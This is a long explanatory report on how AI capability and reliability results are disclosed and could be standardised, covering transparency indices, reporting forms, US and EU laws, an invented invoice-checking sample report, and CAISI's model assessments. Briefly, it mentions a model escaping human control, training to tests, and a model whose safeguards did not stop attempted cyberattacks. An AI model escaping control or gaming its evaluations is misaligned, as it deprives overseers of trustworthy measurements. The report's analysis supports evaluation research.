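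The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest regular measure of disclosure, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle.

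The fall overstates how much companies changed, because the 2025 edition introduced new criteria and covered some companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The gap between companies in the same year is stronger evidence. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than its rivals and stay in business, though IBM may have fewer secrets to protect because its models aren't among the most powerful. The index measures how much a company discloses, not the quality of its tests, so a high score doesn't mean a company's performance figures are right.

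### What a standard form would add

If every company answered the same questions about each test, readers could at least see what was missing. The table lists STREAM's reporting criteria.

| Part of the report | What the company should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The danger and abilities the test concerns; what result would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test and marking | The number and type of questions; the scoring method; how the company wrote and checked the marking criteria; who or what did the marking, how, and how well markers agreed |
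| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were on, and any adjustments for them; how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
| Results | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's and how testers got their best performance; or why there were none, and what to compare the model with instead |
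| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have disproved it, and whether the company committed to that beforehand; forecasts for the near future; how long staff had to study the results before release; notable disagreements |

Most of this would apply to a test on invoices as well as one on pathogens. Much of it also takes little work to report. A company that uses somebody else's benchmark can often copy the number of questions and the human scores from the original publication.

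A more ambitious system takes in every kind of benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 publications on good testing practice and organised their recommendations by the stages of a test's life:

- The design stage covers what the test is supposed to measure, why it is a valid measure of that, and any ethical issues with human participants.
- Before the run, testers record the procedure, the scoring, which items they have held back, and what they have done about contamination.
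- During the run, they log the settings and anything they changed partway through.
- Afterwards, they record who can get the data and who maintains the test.
- The published report covers the results, how the testers reached them, and what somebody else would need to repeat the work.

Software fills in as much of each Evaluation Card as it can from existing databases of benchmarks, results and models. Earlier proposals relied on companies to fill in a new form, and few did. The software also records exactly where each score comes from and what it measures. For example, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" doesn't identify the test, because MATH is a family of mathematics tests. The full record shows that the score measures accuracy on the advanced section of a test called MATH-500, in Artificial Analysis's collection. The card also flags missing settings and gaps in the documentation, and shows whether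 the developer or an outsider reported the score and whether other reports conflict with it.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the instructions or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Readers may be able to find some of the missing settings in documents that the databases don't cover.

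For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Different settings, rather than mistakes, could explain much of that. Still, readers shouldn't put much weight on small differences among scores that can't be checked against another report, because about half of those that can be checked disagree.

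### What a form cannot fix

A company can fill in every field and still have tested badly or reported falsely. Some details of elicitation may also be too sensitive to publish. In those cases, Reed and colleagues suggest that an independent third party check the details and publicly confirm that the company followed good practice.

Selective reporting is harder to deal with, because a form covers only the tests that a company chooses to report. STREAM asks how many times the company ran a test but not how many versions of the model it tried and discarded, so a company in Meta's position could complete the checklist without mentioning the other 26 versions. The best remedy is for companies to announce their tests, settings and model version before testing, and then publish every result. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. Even this would not stop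 a company from practising privately on similar questions first.

The form also depends on agreement about what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on published tests of this may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Companies can't report this risk reliably on a standard form until researchers find a way to measure it.

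### What the law requires

Three laws require, or will soon require, the largest AI developers to report on their models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could fine companies for breaking them from August 2026. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU rules, but Meta declined to do so in 2025.

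*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws as they stood in January 2026, focusing on models that companies use internally. The table combines its findings with the main publication rules.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | A summary of its tests for catastrophic risks when it releases a model | Much the same as in California | A summary of its safety report, but only where that helps to deal with serious risks |
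| What it must send to an authority | Confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter | Much the same as in California | A detailed report when it puts a model on the market |
| Whether the rules cover internal use | Yes, but with vague triggers | Yes, but with vague triggers | Probably, but with less documentation |

In California and New York, the public therefore gets a short account of the most dangerous abilities of released models. The EU's AI Office gets a much longer account, most of which the public may never see. The EU rules also require companies to give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do, which might help with the problem some FactSheet vendors had. None of the three laws requires a company to publish how well its product does ordinary work such as bookkeeping or translation.

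The rules on internal use matter because Anthropic's best internal models already seem to be months ahead of its public ones. Both state laws cover models a company uses "extensively" in its own business, but neither defines the word. They also don't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure between the regular reports. If a company retrained an internal model every week, the authority might not read about the result until up to three months later. It would get a summary of the risks rather than the test data, and neither law provides for an independent check of that summary.

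The EU rules appear to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. They exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research, an exemption Kwon and Casper consider narrow. But the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the main document is the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures rather than the abilities of a particular model. After the first report, the company decides for itself whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

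Each of these laws relies on the company to reveal that an internal model exists, and a regulator can't ask for test results on a model it doesn't know about. New York makes developers register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. California's law protects whistleblowers, so an employee could report some of what a company leaves out, but New York's law has no such protection. New York requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials demand a model's code, data and trained network, but its penalties would apply only once a company released the model.

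Anthropic has proposed stricter federal rules, though developers would still write their own system cards. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, they would have to provide these cards for high-risk models, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

### Disclosure in return for public money

Governments that fund AI development can also make publishing results a condition of their support. By February 2026, India had selected 12 organisations to develop AI models with public support. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for published results from all 12 in eight fields, including programming, cybersecurity and Indian languages. Only Sarvam AI had published results in several of these fields, and most of the organisations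 had published none.

Agarwal (an Indian government official) and Jain warn that a missing score doesn't mean a model is bad. The developer may not have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result. A government that can't tell these cases apart can't judge whether its funding is working. Agarwal and Jain therefore argue that disclosure should count when governments evaluate the AI programmes they fund. The strictest version would make publishing benchmark results a condition of public computing support. This would be easier to enforce than a general disclosure law, since a developer that refused could lose access to the computers, but it wouldn't affect companies that don't need public help.

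The condition would also have to specify the tests. Sarvam's larger model scored 98.6% on MATH-500 and 90.6% on MMLU. Both tests are so close to saturation that none of the leading developers in the comparison reported scores on them. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, it scored 11.2%, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. Sarvam published all three results, but a developer free to choose its own tests could meet the condition by publishing only the first two.

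## What a task-level report would have to measure

Developers who choose their own tests can leave out the ones their systems do badly on. Whoever publishes a task-level report therefore has to choose the tests and set the rules before seeing any results. The table lists what a report on one task would need to state, and why.

| Field | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The work, how many examples, where they came from | The result applies only to similar examples |
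| Product | Name, plan, settings, and version if known | One name can cover several models |
| Tools and instructions | What the product could search or open; the exact wording | GPT-5.5's invoice score was 11 in one set-up and 81 in another |
| Limits | Time, money and attempts allowed | Extra computing can raise a score, and the customer pays for it |
| Human comparison | Who did the same work, how well, how fast, and whether they used AI | 80% is poor if clerks get 97% |
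| Grading | Who or what marked the work, and how often markers agreed | A faulty answer key marks good work as wrong |
| Reliability | Results of repeated runs, with a margin of error | An average hides whether the failures are predictable |
| Errors | What went wrong, how often, and how much it would cost | Some mistakes cost a phone call and others thousands of dollars |
| Cost | Price per run, per check and per correct result | A cheap run can be an expensive way to get a right answer |
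| Dates | When the test took place and when the next one is due | Companies change products without telling anyone |

No standard specifies how to fill in these fields. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent testing practices as "only beginning to emerge". An international network of government AI institutes finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

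### Choosing the tasks

The obvious source of tasks is O*NET, a US government database that splits 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. O*NET OnLine's *Procurement Clerks* lists 18 tasks, including the invoice check: "Compare suppliers' bills with bids and purchase orders to verify accuracy." Nobody could test all 18,796 tasks every quarter, so the publisher needs a rule for choosing which to test.

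O*NET's importance ratings can be too close together to choose tasks by. Voorhees Center's *43 3061.00 Procurement Clerks* reproduces 2022 ratings in which the invoice check gets 88 out of 100 and four other tasks get between 86 and 91. Frequency ratings ignore how long a task takes. Suppose a clerk makes seven five-minute phone calls and does one two-hour analysis each day. The analysis takes more than three times as long as all the calls together, but weighting by frequency would give the calls seven times as much weight as the analysis.

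*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) uses each task's share of working time instead. It multiplies how often workers do a task by how long the task takes each time. O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so a language model compared many pairs of tasks and judged which task in each pair takes longer. The paper then solves for durations that fit those judgments and add up to a normal working day.

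The choice of weights can make a big difference. One influential method gives core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5. By that measure, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take only 16% of the therapist's time. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the 25 occupations on a list of those most exposed to AI. The time estimates rest on a language model's rankings, though the researchers collected data from workers in several occupations to check them.

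Working time is a better default than importance for choosing tasks, but it undervalues short tasks with serious consequences, such as checking a dose, which may take a pharmacist only seconds. The publisher could choose most tasks by working time, add a separate list of tasks where mistakes are dangerous or expensive, and never average their results together.

Combining several occupations takes another set of weights. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 220 tasks from the 44 occupations in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025). They weighted each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and its own share of that sector's jobs. They left wages out of the weights because they had already used wages to value the work, and high pay would have counted twice. *GDPval* used O*NET's ratings to select occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. That is a sensible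 way to find work a language model could attempt, but the resulting tasks can't represent the whole economy.

Testers should choose the examples within a task as carefully as the tasks themselves. If one invoice in 20 contains a mistake that a clerk should catch, a random sample of 200 will have about ten faulty invoices, and a product that approved every invoice would score about 95%. The tester should include far more faulty invoices, say 60 out of 200, and report the results for good and faulty ones separately. Each firm can then weight the two results by the share of its own invoices that are faulty.

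### Limits, human comparison and grading

The tester should allow as much time and money as a customer would plausibly spend. Removing those limits would reveal more about what a product can do, but the report is for people who have to pay for the computing. Zeinali and colleagues counted the cost of every AI run, including runs that failed or ran out of time, since a customer would pay for those too.

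The conclusion can depend on which people the AI is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, with experts who worked without AI and then with experts who used it. The experts with AI took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI. The estimated net value of the model's work fell by 70%, although its output was the same. As more clerks use AI, a comparison with clerks who don't will increasingly overstate what a firm gains from automating the job. The tester also has to give the clerks the same documents as the product and report the clerks' mistakes, since people make errors when checking invoices too.

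To grade an AI system's work on invoices, two clerks can each work out the right answers, with a third to settle disagreements. Skipping this step risks grading against wrong answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, contained errors. AI agents' accuracy rose significantly when the researchers removed those tasks.

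A report that covers open-ended work needs a judge to assess it. Zeinali and colleagues used an AI model to decide whether GLM 5.2's work was at least as good as an expert's, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 cases. The sample is small, but the judge and the experts disagreed in more than a quarter of cases, so a gap of a few points between two products could easily come from the judge. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST notes in draft guidance that automated tests work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Checking invoices fits that description, unlike teaching a class.

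### Two products that both score 80%

Suppose a tester runs two products five times on each of the same 200 invoices, and each succeeds in 80% of its 1,000 runs. Product A has an 80% chance of success on every invoice. Product B always succeeds on 150 invoices and has a 20% chance on each of the other 50, which also averages 80%.

A gets all five runs right on 33% of the invoices (0.8⁵). B does on 75%, because it never fails on the easy invoices and almost never gets a hard one right five times in a row. The table shows roughly how many invoices would have each number of successful runs.

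| Successful runs out of five | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 150 |
| 4 | 82 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |

Anyone who saw this table could tell the products apart, but a tester who ran each invoice only once would see about 160 successes for both.

The two products also have different margins of error. The 200 invoices are a sample of all the similar invoices a product might meet, so the margin depends on how much the score varies from one invoice to the next. If an invoice's score is the fraction of its five runs that succeeded, and *V* is the variance of those scores, then

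95% margin = 1.96 × √(V / 200)

For A, every invoice is equally hard, so all the variation is due to chance. The variance of a single run is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and averaging five runs cuts it to 0.032. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.032 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points.

For B, luck affects only the hard quarter of the invoices and contributes 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.008. The invoices also differ in difficulty. Three quarters have success rates 0.2 above the average and one quarter have rates 0.6 below it, which adds 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12. *V* is therefore 0.128, and the margin is about 5 points.

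A tester who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would calculate a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.16 / 1,000), or 2.5 points, for both products. That is right for A but half the true figure for B, because five runs of one hard invoice reveal little about invoices in general. *evalci* (2026), citing earlier work by Miller, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those testers usually publish. With five runs per task, the ratio can't exceed √5, or about 2.2, unless the tasks are also related.

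Extra runs would barely help with B, because even unlimited runs on the same 200 invoices would leave a margin of 4.8 points. Testing 1,000 different invoices once each would cut the margin to 2.5 points, but the tester could no longer tell B from A. Running each of 200 invoices five times is a reasonable compromise. It also takes 1,000 runs, which at $2 a run would cost $2,000 per product.

The report should also make clear what the margin refers to. For somebody who cared only about these 200 invoices, B's margin would be 1.2 points, since luck would be the only source of error. NIST argues in a separate document that testers should state explicitly the statistical model they use to analyse results.

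### What research has found about reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. One of their 12 measures is consistency, which they calculate as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At the true success rates, Product A would score 0.36 and Product B 0.84.

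Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. All the models had fairly low consistency, so a model that could do a task often failed at it on another attempt. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Most models coped well with induced tool failures and changes in data format, but several did noticeably worse on reworded requests, so a task-level report should include some runs with reworded instructions.

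The models had become better at matching their confidence to their average success rate, but on GAIA they hadn't clearly improved at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The second ability is more useful to an accounts department. If Product B reported 80% confidence for every invoice, its confidence would match its average success rate, but nobody could use it to pick out the invoices that need checking.

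This evidence comes from two tests, each run with a single harness, and all three companies have since released stronger models. It gives good reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy, but it isn't a reliable guide to how consistent the latest products are.

### What a correct result costs

Suppose a run costs $2 and a person charges $5 to check the result, so each attempt costs $7. The firm runs the product again whenever the check finds a mistake. Assume for now that checks catch every mistake.

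A needs 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 attempts per invoice on average, which costs $8.75. B needs one attempt on each easy invoice but 1 / 0.2 = 5 on each hard one. That averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 attempts, or $14. If a clerk charges $12 per invoice without AI, A is 27% cheaper than the clerk and B is 17% more expensive, although both products have the same average score and price.

When B fails on an invoice, however, the firm would do better to pay the clerk $12 than to retry. B fails only on hard invoices, so retries would cost another $35 on average. The table compares the options.

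| Cost per correct invoice | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Retry until the check finds no mistake | $8.75 | $14.00 |
| Try once, then give failures to a clerk | $9.40 | $9.40 |
| Give hard invoices to a clerk from the start | No hard group | $8.25 |
| Clerk does everything | $12.00 | $12.00 |

B is therefore the most expensive option if the firm keeps retrying and the cheapest if it can recognise the hard invoices in advance. A report that gave only the average and the price per run would not help the firm choose between these policies.

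The prices are hypothetical but plausible. O*NET OnLine lists procurement clerks' median pay as $23.32 an hour, so $12 buys about 31 minutes of a clerk's time, before overheads. Zeinali and colleagues spent about $1.92 per task running GLM 5.2, although those tasks were much longer than checking an invoice. Their estimate of the model's value left out the cost of finding out which results were good, which is most of the cost in the invoice example.

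The results also depend on checks being perfect. If checks catch only 90% of errors, a firm that keeps retrying will accept wrong answers on 2.4% of invoices with A and 7.1% with B. Retrying makes this worse for B because each new attempt at a hard invoice is another chance for the check to miss a wrong answer. If the firm would check the clerk's work too, the clerk costs $17, and both products are cheaper than the clerk under every policy in the table.

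A firm could skip the checks and pay $2 per invoice, but a fifth of the results would be wrong. Skipping checks saves $7.40 per invoice compared with trying once and giving failures to a clerk, so it is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs less than $7.40 / 0.2, or $37.

### Serious and trivial mistakes

An average of $37 per mistake could mean that every mistake costs about $37, or that most are harmless and a few are very expensive. A needlessly held invoice might require a phone call and an apology. Paying for 200 chairs that never arrived could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The report should sort mistakes by their consequences and give the number of each kind.

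Rabanser and colleagues weight rule violations 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The latest models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones. The researchers average their other measures into an overall reliability score but leave violations out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

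*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and does not combine results into an overall score. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test begins, so that no one can adjust them to suit a favourite product. The publisher might decide, for example, to fail any product that approves more than 2% of faulty invoices.

No affordable test can rule out rare but serious mistakes. If a product makes no serious mistakes on 200 invoices, its true rate could still be 1.5%, because a product with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none. Running each invoice five times adds little information if such mistakes depend on the invoice. At that rate, a firm that handles 10,000 invoices a month could face 150 serious mistakes a month, so the report should give the 1.5% upper limit instead of saying "none".

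### Replacing secret tasks without breaking the series

The tasks should be secret, but every test sends them to the company that makes the product. The publisher therefore can't use the same 200 invoices for years, even if it never publishes them. Secret data already has some official backing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the US government's new testing platform will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas.

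The writers could replace 50 of the 200 invoices in each edition, matching the new ones to the old by currency, number of deliveries and type of fault. ADeLe's ratings of what a question requires could help them do the same for tasks with less clear-cut features. The tester would run every product once on all 250 invoices, old and new, then publish the 50 retired ones so that outsiders could check the answers.

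Keeping 150 invoices in the test from one edition of the report to the next makes the scores comparable over time. If two editions shared no invoices, each of B's scores would have a margin of error of 5 points, and the change between them would have a margin of about 7 (√(5² + 5²)). A real improvement of 6 points could then be mistaken for chance. Reusing invoices removes most of that noise because their difficulty stays the same.

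The new invoices may still be harder than the ones they replace. The tester can measure this by running a saved copy of an open-weight model, which no company can change, on both groups. If it gets 60% of the old invoices right and 54% of the new ones, the new group is about six points harder for that model, and the whole set of 200 is 1.5 points harder. Repeating the runs makes the comparison more precise, because it concerns only these particular invoices. The tester should also use several saved models, because an invoice that is harder for one may be easier for another.

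The overlap can also reveal leaks. If a product improves on the old invoices but not on the new ones, its developer may have trained it on the old ones, deliberately or by accident. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that software can vary automatically, for example by renaming fields or reordering the data. Software could likewise change an invoice's supplier, prices and quantities, and work out the new answer. But a developer can train a product on a pattern as well as on particular numbers, so people would still have to think of new kinds of mistakes.

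A new edition every three months would match how often the leading companies release models, with an earlier test whenever a company announces a big change. Between editions, the tester could, at little expense, rerun a few of the invoices that a product has always got right. If a product like B failed several of these, that would be a fairly clear sign that the company had changed something.

### Testing people who work with AI

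A clerk and an AI product together may do better or worse than either would alone. The cost comparison assumed that a clerk catches every mistake for $5, but a test of the product alone can't show whether that is true. Clerks who see "approved" on the screen might stop reading carefully, or might distrust the product and redo everything.

Researchers can measure how AI affects people's performance with a randomised trial, in which people are assigned by chance to work with or without AI. The difference in performance between the groups is often called uplift. In the invoice example, a trial would measure how long clerks took and how many faulty invoices they approved, with and without the product's verdict.

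NIST is writing separate guidance for such trials and for automated tests of AI alone. On November 24 it released a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for superintelligence). There is no final official standard yet, and NIST is accepting comments on the draft until February 22, 2027, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

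Trials have problems that tests of AI alone don't have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the group without AI may use it anyway, and that colleagues in different groups may influence each other. The company may also update the model partway through the trial. Researchers therefore need to keep the model version the same throughout and check who is using it. They should also report how experienced the participants are, both at the job and with AI, because a result for novices may not hold for experts. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same difficulties, based on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials.

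Keeping AI away from the comparison group is getting harder. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which people reproduce the results of research papers with or without OpenAI's Codex. Those without it may search the web but must add "-ai" to every Google search to hide the AI-written summary. A comparison group without AI is useful for measuring AI's full effect. But few offices still work that way, so a firm deciding whether to buy a new product would learn more from a comparison with clerks who use their normal tools.

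Trials also need many participants. The proposed guidelines require a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Suppose the product saves clerks 22% of their time, the same percentage by which it would cut costs if they tried it once and then did the failures themselves. If the time per invoice typically varies by half its average and each clerk does one invoice, a trial would need about 140 clerks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the saving, compared with about 80 at the usual level. The trial would need fewer clerks if each did several invoices, but results from the same clerk are no more independent than five runs of one invoice.

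A trial this large could take months, and the company might replace the product before it ended. But without one, researchers would have to rely on people's impressions, and METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. It is probably best to test products on their own every quarter and run trials less often on a few important tasks. Even an old trial can show how many of a product's mistakes people tend to miss, and the tester can use that figure instead of assuming people catch every mistake.

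### A sample report

The sample below is for Product B. All its details are invented, but the results are consistent with the calculations above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare an invoice with the purchase order and delivery records, then approve or hold it |
| Examples | 200 secret invoices in English from 25 US firms; 50 have several deliveries; 60 have a fault that a clerk should catch |
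| Product | Product B, business plan, default settings; version 4.2 on screen; company does not disclose the model |
| Tools and instructions | Can read purchase and delivery records; no web search; full instructions in the appendix |
| Limits | One attempt, ten minutes and $3 per run |
| Human comparison | Four experienced clerks, 50 invoices each, without AI: 97% correct, 31 minutes and $12 per invoice |
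| Grading | Two other clerks wrote the answers separately and agreed on 194 of 200; a third settled the rest |
| Average success | 80%, with a margin of 5 points for similar invoices |
| Repeated runs | All five runs correct on 150 invoices (75%); all five wrong on 16 (8%) |
| By type of invoice | One delivery: 100%; several deliveries: 20% |
| Reworded instructions | 79% in 200 extra runs |
| Needless holds | 120 of 700 runs on good invoices (17%) |
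| Faulty invoices approved | 80 of 300 runs (27%); 18 of these, on five invoices, would have overpaid by more than $1,000 |
| Minimum standard set before the test | Approve no more than 2% of faulty invoices: failed |
| Cost | $2 per run and $5 per check |
| Cost per correct invoice, if checks catch every error | $14.00 with retries; $9.40 if a clerk takes over after one failure; $8.25 if a clerk does all invoices with several deliveries |
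| Effect on clerks who use it | Not tested |
| Dates | Tested November 16–20, 2026; next test in February 2027, or sooner if the company announces a new version |

A firm could use the row on invoice types to estimate its own results. For example, if half of its orders arrive in several deliveries, it could expect only 60% of its invoices to be handled correctly.

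## Who could keep the reports going

The sample report includes a promise to test again in February 2027. To keep that promise, a publisher would need money and staff that outlast a single grant or government. It would also need access to the products, independence from their makers and from politicians, technical skill, a wide range of tasks, and the freedom and willingness to publish results that annoy a powerful company. No existing institution has all of these.

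### What the reports would cost and who would pay

Testing one product on 200 invoices, five times each at $2 a run, costs $2,000. Testing ten products on 100 tasks of that size four times a year would cost $8 million a year in computing.

Expert markers could cost far more. Software can compare an invoice decision with an agreed answer, but a person has to read a legal memo or a market analysis. Suppose half of the 100 tasks need an expert, who is paid $60 an hour and takes half an hour to mark each piece of work. Marking all 1,000 runs would cost $30,000 per product, or $60 million a year across the 50 tasks. Marking one run of each example instead of all five would cut this to $12 million, but readers would learn less about reliability on those tasks.

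A report on 100 tasks would therefore cost about $20 million a year, not counting the salaries of the people who write the tasks and run the tests. A first version with 20 tasks, half of them marked by experts, would cost about $4 million. These figures are illustrative, and a run would cost much more than $2 if the task took an AI agent hours.

Buyers are unlikely to pay for routine testing, because the results are what economists call a public good. One reader can use them without leaving less for others, and it's hard to charge for a figure that anyone can repeat. Testing ten products on invoices would cost $80,000 a year in computing. If the results saved 10,000 firms $200 each, they would be worth $2 million, but no single firm would spend $80,000 to save $200.

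Some private testers, such as Artificial Analysis, already give results away and make their money from services to businesses. That works for tests that attract paying customers, but a test of whether AI can write a school's letters to parents probably wouldn't attract many. Large companies can afford to test products on their own work, but they have no reason to share what they learn with competitors.

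A better objection is that governments can fail too, for example by suppressing results. The public-good argument is a reason to find money beyond what individual buyers will pay, but it doesn't settle who should run the tests.

### The American testing center

The obvious candidate in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

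The center's published work is good. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own results had suggested it was level with models released only two months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of the nine were held-out tests.

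CAISI combines the results much as Epoch AI does for its index, but on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a question that GPT-5.5 would get right half the time, DeepSeek would be right about 7% of the time. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and a different weighting could change the gap.

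CAISI next assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The table gives some of the percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software tools in another programming language (held-out) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
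| Repairing faults in real software | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| Building attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 21 | Not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Competition mathematics for schools | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The held-out test separates the models far better than the mathematics does. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the held-out test.

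The assessment also shows the value of official access and careful elicitation. For the capability tests, CAISI ran the American models without the outer safeguards of the public versions. On mathematics, it gave the models a prompt Z.ai recommends, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of a third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares how well Kimi K3 and other models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

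CAISI doesn't appear to have published a comparable report devoted to an American model. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, published such reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart in late 2024. CAISI's reports still include American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17 points on one programming test and lost by six on another. But the public sees those scores only when a Chinese company releases a model that CAISI considers worth assessing.

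CAISI knows much more than it publishes. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

### What the June 2026 order changed

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

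The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no such instruction and doesn't mention CAISI. It assigns the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and NIST's director is only one of several officials to be consulted. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for telling the public.

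If the Journal's sources were right, the pause came from officials' instructions, which their successors could reverse without changing the order. The pause also didn't stop all assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but includes Z.ai's market value on July 17, so CAISI must have finished it more than five weeks after the reported pause. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on July 23. Perhaps the pause had ended by then or never applied to Chinese models, but the order doesn't settle which.

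NIST's list of recent AI news shows no assessment of a particular model since July. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, since the center still issues guidance on methods, including the November draft on uplift. But the public can't learn from guidance on methods how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 did on a test.

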